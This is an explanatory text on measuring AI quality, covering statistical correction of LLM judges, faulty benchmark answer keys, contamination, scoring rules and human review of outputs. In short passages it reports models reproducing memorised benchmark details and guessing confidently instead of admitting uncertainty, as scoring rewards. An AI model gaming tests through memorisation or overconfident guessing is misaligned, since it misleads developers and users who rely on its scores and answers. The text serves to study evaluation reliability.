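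A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge in the example had disagreed with the clinicians on 20% of outputs, the margin would have been 6.2 points. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the AI labels a weight between 0 and 1, which it estimates from the data:

corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + weight × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

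A weight of 1 gives the 84% above, and a weight of 0 gives the clinicians' 85%. With enough data, the result is never less precise than the human labels alone, but with very few labels, PPI can do worse than ordinary statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore sets a minimum of 15 human labels in its software, which is enough to run the calculation but far too few for a precise estimate.

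PPI corrects an average, not the individual labels. It shows that the judge is too lenient by about 6 points, but not which of the 9,000 approved outputs are wrong. It also treats the human labels as correct, so if the clinicians overlook kidney disease, the corrected figure will have the same error.

### The human labels that remain necessary

A developer who has successfully replaced annotators still needs people to label a separate random sample of outputs from each model being compared. An AI judge that favours its own model's answers may score one assistant 6 points too high and another accurately, so applying the same correction to both would rank them wrongly. The developer also needs to renew the sample when the judge changes. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model may return different verdicts later, even under the same name.

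Rare dangers require a separate set of labelled answers, because a random sample will contain hardly any examples of them. Specialists can collect or write 100 dangerous answers and count how many the judge approves. If it approves none, its false acceptance rate for dangers of that kind is probably below 3%. The result only covers dangers the specialists thought of, so they should keep adding new examples from complaints and reviewed conversations.

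When the people affected hold different views, the developer needs enough annotators from each group to test the model against each group separately. Some labels have to come from people who know more than the original annotators, such as a pharmacist in the ibuprofen example.

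## Testing a model against human-labelled answers

Before releasing a model, developers validate it with a held-out test. They keep the test questions out of the training data because a model that has seen the answers can score well from memory. People answer the questions to create the answer key, and the model's score is the proportion of its answers that match the key. A benchmark is a test that many developers share.

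### The margin of error

A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If they are a random sample of the questions the model will face, the standard error shows how much the score would typically vary from one sample to the next:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose a medical AI assistant answers 450 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the true accuracy is plausibly between 87% and 93%. Halving the margin would take 2,000 questions in total.

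When two versions of a model take the same test, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose a new version raises the score on a 500-question test from 90% to 92% by correcting 20 of the old errors and making 10 new ones. The standard error of the 2-point gain is roughly √(20 + 10) / 500, or 1.1 points, so the 95% margin is 2.1 points and the gain could still be due to chance. If the new version had corrected 40 errors and made 30 new ones, the gain would be the same but the margin would be 3.3 points.

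A single attempt at each question does not measure consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models were right on 96–98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success across four related prompts. Much of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four prompts in a row right 89% of the time if its failures are independent. The lower figure is still the better guide to how reliable the model would be for a patient who asks four questions.

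### What a wrong answer key does to a score

If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that is always right scores about 95%, because it loses the mark wherever the key is wrong. The general formula is:

score = a(1 − e) + m × e

Here e is the share of questions with a wrong key, a is the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m is how often it gives the key's wrong answer. A model that is always right has a = 1 and m = 0. A model that has memorised the test has m = 1 and scores 100%, so a score well above 95% on this test is a reason to suspect memorisation.

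Wrong answers in the key matter most when models are accurate. On this test, two models with true accuracies of 99% and 98% would score about 94% and 93%. The second model makes twice as many mistakes as the first, but they appear to fail about 7 and 6 questions in 100, respectively. Adding questions with the same rate of wrong answers in the key would not help, and the margin of error does not include this problem.

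A test can also mark a right answer wrong when its key is correct. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong lists ambiguous questions and grading faults alongside wrong keys, such as a program that rejects "4.00" when the key is "4". *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that on NQ-open, a set of factual questions, matching answers against short reference texts rejected 37–39% of the right ones.

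### Early audits

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and crowdworkers checked them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The team estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on the corrected items, so labelling errors can lead a developer to pick the wrong model.

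MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, was for years the standard test of a language model's knowledge. For MMLU-Redux, published in 2024, experts rechecked 5,700 of the questions and estimated that 6.5% of the whole set contained errors. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in 2025, when leading models were already scoring close to the maximum on tests such as MMLU. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions to compete for a $500,000 prize pool, and the final version has 2,500 questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes each answer as unambiguous and easily verifiable. The makers also ran a bug bounty, and by April 2025 they had removed every error the public had correctly flagged.

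Many errors remained in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos's (2025) summary of the results, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

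The way the makers selected questions probably made this worse. They kept only questions that leading models got wrong, and a wrong key makes a correct answer look wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. Filtering alone raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%.

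In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted the question eight times as a cross-check, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. For each of the others that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed unresolved.

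In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model is used for both. The answer key gave a rate below 1, because of tiny numerical differences between hardware operations, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

These counts do not mean that nearly three quarters of HLE's answers were wrong, because some revisions only corrected the worked solution, which does not affect scores, and the team was deliberately cautious about what it passed. HLE's makers reviewed a health-focused subset and found that experts disagreed on 18% of the questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The error rate reported for a difficult test therefore depends a good deal on whose judgement is enough to count an answer as wrong.

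The corrections raised the tested models' scores by roughly 8 to 12 points. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer. Part of this second gain may come from how the team chose questions to repair, since it partly relied on disagreement between the models and the answer key. The order of the models hardly changed, so the faulty keys had mainly made all of them look worse than they were.

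The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with this version in October. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. If the two models had answered separate samples of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on that 4-point difference would be about 4.1 points. They answered the same questions, so the real margin is probably smaller, but calculating it requires the question-by-question results.

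### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and its solution counts only if the changed code passes tests the model cannot see. The developers who originally fixed the fault wrote those tests for their own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

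OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The first came from an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests passed only solutions that contained a function named `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description did not mention. One description asked for a single fix, but its tests checked three.

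That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. The audit covered only problems that a model had struggled with, so it could find tests that reject good code but was poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad code.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the test during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter that the task description left out, but GPT-5.2 mentioned it in its written reasoning, having learned of it from the software's release notes. When prompted, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some original fixes.

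OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted this advice after a further audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The first review found 200 broken tasks and the second found 249, which led to an estimate that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The best models had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some broken ones. They passed some because weak tests accepted incomplete fixes, and they may have guessed or remembered the requirements for others.

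Keeping a test private prevents contamination, and 60% of Artificial Analysis's main index now comes from private tests or tests with withheld answers. But outsiders cannot audit a hidden answer key the way FutureHouse audited HLE's. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that use services such as email, is a compromise. Its public set has 396 tasks, and another 400 are visible only to the lead author and the contractors who built them. A second contractor compared several models' attempts at each task to tell faults in the task from mistakes by the models.

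### Using models to find faulty keys

Expert time is scarce, so auditors often use models' answers to decide which questions people should recheck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a manual review of every question in a statistics test that at most one model had answered correctly. Reviewers found two questions with wrong answer keys. The others were either hard or missing an image or other context that models needed to answer them.

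When several models give the same answer and it differs from the key, that is stronger evidence that the key is wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Yue and Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from three companies. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' answer was right in 61.

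However, the method missed many errors. Of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, the models unanimously opposed only 34. This overlap gives a rough estimate of the total number of errors. If the experts and the models missed errors independently, there would be about 158 wrong keys (85 × 63 / 34), of which the two methods together had found 114. The true number is probably higher, because both are more likely to notice obvious errors.

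Models can also agree on a wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors would predict. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that on three sets of medical questions, 13–22% of the answers on which all eight candidates agreed were wrong according to the key. Some of those keys may be wrong, but an auditor who adopted the models' answer every time would risk replacing correct keys with wrong ones. A useful check in the paper was to have the models read retrieved evidence against their answer, after which they abandoned 14–27% of the wrong unanimous answers but only 3–6% of the right ones.

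*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more careful audit of a medical exam. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 questions. Most were ones on which the leading models disagreed or all 12 tested models failed, with 60 that every model had solved mixed in. Claude had to choose its own answer, without seeing any model's, before rating the answer key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, then rejected 11 of Claude's 136 objections. Among the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, 60 objections survived, but only 4 concerned plainly wrong keys and 39 concerned ambiguous or flawed questions. Dropping all 125 suspect questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. A specialist should still confirm any change to a medical key.

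Comparing the official answers to repeated questions tests their consistency without models or experts. The exams behind *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reuse questions from year to year, and the official keys agree on them 99.91% of the time. Differences between models of less than about 0.1 points are therefore meaningless on this test. The keys' real error rate could be much higher than 0.09%, since consistent answers can still be wrong.

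### Tests in which people judge the work

Much professional work has no single right answer, so HealthBench has an AI judge apply rubrics instead of an answer key. Other tests have people compare finished pieces of work, partly because AI judges still miss things that people notice. In *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), people recognised 94.4% of the replies that neglected what a user had said earlier, while the best AI judge recognised 63.9%.

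OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, contains tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced members of each occupation wrote the tasks, and other members compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. Pairs of experts agreed on about 71% of comparisons, close to the 73% for InstructGPT's annotators, so an average over many comparisons is more reliable than a single verdict. Presentation also influences the results. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and formatting, and GPT-5 for accuracy.

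The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a paid professional's. The team reported that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this does not show that they could recognise a rare success. The best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and two judges who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time.

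Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. At that level, judges answering at random would agree only about half the time, so agreement measured on current outputs would be far more informative. With 240 projects, the score has a margin of error of about 6 points. The index also leaves out work that depends on talking to the client, and judges cannot correct that bias in the choice of projects.

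Both tests cover a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage in 29 selected benchmarks. Mercor sells expert-made data, so it has an interest in finding gaps. It acknowledges that a longer list of benchmarks would raise the coverage.

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, uses the largest and least screened group of judges. Visitors type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the AI models by the resulting ratings. In a 2024 study by its founders, visitors' votes matched experts' choices 72–83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79–90% of the time.

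Chatbot Arena's voters favour long answers with headings and lists, and in 2024 the site began to publish rankings that adjust for this. Developers can also exploit chance by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the best would appear about 20 points better than it really was. A larger problem for reliability is that the votes show which answers people prefer, not whether those answers are correct.

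### How marking rules reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns 0, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs one point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and declining is better. More generally, if a wrong answer costs k points, guessing pays only when:

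probability of being right > k / (1 + k)

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers choose between versions using scores that only mark answers right or wrong. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can decline when its confidence is lower. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

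OpenAI published figures with the paper that show how much the rule matters. They come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and the last column applies a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, which gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

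Some current tests measure guessing directly. Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, its set of 3,000 factual questions, to calculate a model's "hallucination rate". This is the share of questions on which the model guessed instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. In October and November 2026, the firm reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort settings differed, but a range this wide suggests that frequent guessing results from training choices and that developers can reduce it.

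A low rate is not enough on its own, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* therefore gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and the avoidance of guesses a separate weight of 5%. If a model knows half of the answers and declines the rest, starting to guess improves its combined score only if it is right more than half the time, the same threshold as with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

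A model can also answer and admit that it is unsure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong attempts. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for this, although a warning could lead a patient to call a pharmacist.

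## Human review of outputs in use

Tests before release cover only the questions somebody thought to include, so many organisations also have people check a model's outputs in use. Reviewers can check outputs before they take effect, afterwards, or only when something seems wrong.

With approval before action, an output is used only after a person accepts it. A pharmacist might read each of the medical assistant's replies before the patient sees it, which can prevent harm but takes time for every reply. With sampling afterwards, replies go straight to patients and the pharmacist later reads some of them. This is too late for a patient who has already taken ibuprofen with warfarin, but the developer learns how often the assistant is wrong and can withdraw it. With intervention on alarm, a person steps in only when a program or a user reports a problem. This takes the least reviewer time, but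 problems that go unreported are missed.

An alarm can perform badly for a long time without its users noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had tested it independently. A later test on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff see alerts one patient at a time, so it is hard for them to notice such a pattern.

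### What a reviewer has to do

The argument that human review makes outputs reliable rests on four premises:

1. The reviewer can recognise a wrong output.
2. The reviewer looks for errors instead of assuming that the output is right.
3. A reviewer who notices an error acts on it.
4. The reviewer's changes improve the results on balance.

Small weaknesses at each step of a review can combine to let many errors through. A reviewer who could recognise 80% of errors, checks carefully 80% of the time and acts on 80% of the errors noticed will stop only about 51% of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, can affect both how carefully reviewers check and whether they act on the errors they notice.

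### Recognising an error

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) measured which errors people recognise. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and asked whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had supplied these figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of which emissions count, although the rules were on the screen.

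Experts can also lack the necessary knowledge. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos and then saw an AI judge's scores and comments. One video about cell division placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. The AI judge pointed this out, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One said they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

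Some errors cannot be seen in any single output. A hiring model that favours one group of applicants can make recommendations that each look defensible, so somebody has to compare many decisions to detect the bias. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, reports on University of Washington studies of this problem.

Reviewers may also lose the ability to recognise errors. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths called adenomas that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop.

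### Looking for errors

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports how often the radiologists chose the right category:

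| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The differences combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they would be with a system in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The study is good evidence that experience reduces automation bias without removing it, but it can't show how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice.

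A smaller study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service did include readings without AI. On cases where the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A missing alarm can evidently mislead people as much as a false suggestion. This particularly concerns intervention on alarm, where the absence of an alarm is the only information a reviewer gets about most outputs.

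Training people to use AI doesn't necessarily prevent over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a team led by Ihsan Qazi tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six cases and could choose whether to consult a language model's suggestions. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the team had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

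A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Participants did not become more careful after three wrong suggestions at the start, or less careful after three right ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help either. The researchers suggest that people were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the task limited their performance.

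Over-reliance may also have little to do with whether advice comes from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

Evidence from real clinics also suggests that doctors don't simply copy an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Most of the patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, who received the chatbot's report, including a preliminary diagnosis. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received a report from the notes of those who hadn't. Consultations were 28.7% shorter with the report.

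This is reassuring, but the trial did not test whether doctors catch errors, because nobody planted any. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report and then examined the patient themselves. A reviewer who has only the AI's output is much less able to catch errors.

### Acting on an error

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people correct errors that are easy to recognise. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10, said to come from either a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

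When the original mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, which is 22% more error with the AI label. When the original mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The extra deference to AI was clearest among younger, better educated and more technically confident teachers, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

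The label had a small effect compared with the original mark. Leaving the mark at 5 would have produced an error of 3 points, and the average error was between 1.4 and 1.9 points whatever the label. The teachers could have found the fair mark by counting the right answers. Some may have thought a mark of 2 too discouraging, but the results suggest that a first answer influences the person who checks it even when a human wrote it.

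Extra work can discourage people from reporting errors. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, whether wrong or correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Such reluctance to reject suggestions would be harmful for advice about warfarin, where approving a wrong answer is much worse than rechecking a right one.

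The results of *EduPanel* are harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues replaced some of the AI judge's scores with wrong ones before showing them to the experts, who could rate their agreement with each AI score and revise their own rating. The experts often disagreed with the wrong scores but changed their own ratings in only 21% of these cases, compared with 17% for correct AI scores. The team concludes that experts often notice an error without acting on it.

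However, the experts had recorded their own ratings before they saw the AI's, so an expert who thought the AI's score was wrong had no reason to change their own. Doing nothing was often the right response. When the AI's score contained a planted error, only 17% of the experts' revisions moved towards the error and away from the correct score. In ordinary review, the AI's output goes ahead unless somebody changes it, so doing nothing would let the error through.

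### Improving the result

A reviewer who stops some errors can still make the results worse by introducing errors into correct outputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a Yale trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants did professional tasks, such as revising a financial report, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experts graded the work out of 7, and a grade of at least 5 doubled a participant's pay.

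Experts graded analysis and writing tasks done by people alone, by people with a model, and by models alone. People averaged 3.52 alone and 4.34 with a model. Weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, so people improved on their answers. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 or slightly higher alone, but people who used them still averaged about 4.35. Merali concludes that people lowered the quality of the best models' work towards their own level.

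This evidence is indirect because participants worked with a chatbot rather than reviewing a finished answer. Some may have asked for help with only part of the task, or stopped once the work seemed good enough. The trial shows that a person with a strong model can produce worse work than the model alone, but not that a reviewer would make a good draft worse.

Sánchez reports a similar result from a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which is not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Over-reliance can't explain the physicians' lower scores, since those who copied the model's answers would have scored much higher.

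Radiologists can also rely on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues argue that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI than to a person assisted by the AI.

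The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from cancer screening. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with AI support. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women rather than 5.0, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, a sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI. In a bowel examination trial of 685 patients, AI that highlighted possible adenomas raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40.4% to 54.8%.

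Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a highlighted area and decide whether it is suspicious, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis may have to repeat most of the reasoning. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results, and it implies that the same reviewer could be effective at checking one kind of output and nearly useless at checking another.

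### A worked example with 1,000 outputs

The *EduPanel* experiment provides both rates needed to calculate what a review achieves. The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct AI scores. Suppose a reviewer with these rates checks 1,000 replies from the medical assistant, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
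| Wrong reply | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Correct reply | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

The reviewer passes 28 of the 50 wrong replies, a false acceptance rate of 56%. Among the replies that pass, 3.2% are wrong (28/883), compared with 5% before review. Only 19% of the flagged replies are wrong (22/117).

Whether the review helps depends on what happens to the 117 flagged replies. If the reviewer corrects all 22 wrong ones but introduces errors into more than 22 of the 95 correct ones, or about 23%, patients get more wrong answers than without review. Suppose the assistant improves and only 10 of its 1,000 replies are wrong. The same reviewer would then catch about 4 errors and flag 99 correct replies, and the review would do more harm than good if the reviewer introduced errors into more than about 4% of those correct replies. A reviewer who helped with an early version of a model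 can therefore make the results worse with a later, more accurate one.

These rates are only a rough guide, partly because detection depended on the size of the error. Experts caught 29% of planted scores that differed from the original by two points on the five-point scale, and 55% of those that differed by four. The team had told the experts that the AI could be wrong and had asked them to verify its scores. Errors were also common, and people tend to miss a larger share when errors are rare, so a busy pharmacist might catch fewer.

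### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who form their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians answered questions about a filmed patient with chest pain, then read GPT-4's advice and reconsidered their answers. An organisation that records reviewers' answers before and after they see the advice can count how often the advice corrects a mistake and how often it introduces one.

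The order probably helped the experts in *EduPanel* resist planted errors. When the experts saw genuine AI scores, their average distance from the correct score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The study had no group that rated the videos twice without AI, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Agreement between the experts also rose, from an alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat this as separate evidence of a benefit, but people who have all seen the same AI score will tend to agree more even if the score is wrong.

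The disadvantage is that the reviewer has to do the whole task before reading the output. For the warfarin question, that might mean writing down "raises bleeding risk, see a pharmacist" before opening the assistant's reply. For a 20-page report, it would remove most of the reason for using a model. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026) describes work on the Duolingo English Test in which human review amplified false signals from an AI, and changes to the task's design restored reviewers' independent judgment. Similar changes may therefore provide some of the benefit without requiring the reviewer to do the whole task first.

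### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

An organisation usually can't tell how many errors its reviewers miss, because missed errors go unrecorded. It can estimate the number by secretly adding known errors to the outputs under review and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as developers check annotators with gold items, whose correct labels are already known. The planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, or the estimate will be misleading. If the outputs are replies to patients, the planted ones must never be sent.

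A handful of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors one reviewer catches, so pooling a team's results to improve the process is more practical than ranking individuals.

Planted errors also make it possible to estimate the model's true error rate from a sample:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example above, the reviewer flagged 11.7% of replies, so a developer who counted every flag as an error would estimate more than twice the true error rate. The formula gives (0.117 − 0.10) / (0.44 − 0.10), or 5%. But even with 1,000 reviewed replies, this estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, because dividing by 0.34 nearly triples the uncertainty. Sampling more replies is therefore a poor substitute for a reviewer who can recognise errors. If a specialist settled each of the 117 flagged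 cases, false alarms would drop out of the calculation and the estimate would be much more precise.

### Directing attention to risky outputs

When reviewers can't read everything, they can focus on outputs that are likely to be wrong or would do the most harm. Suppose a pharmacist has time for 200 of the 1,000 replies. A random 200 would contain about 10 of the 50 errors, and a pharmacist who catches 44% of the errors in the replies they read would find 4 or 5. If the 200 replies in which the model was least confident contained 30 of the errors, the pharmacist would find about 13.

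Sending only low-confidence answers to a person works only if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong. If an assistant were highly confident that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the pharmacist would never see that error. It is therefore sensible to send a person all questions about certain medicines, however confident the model is, and a random sample of the rest. MASAI used a version of this approach. The AI scored each examination for risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest ones while one radiologist read the others.

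A system can also help reviewers decide how closely to read each output. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of which came with seriously wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating of its advice on each case. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

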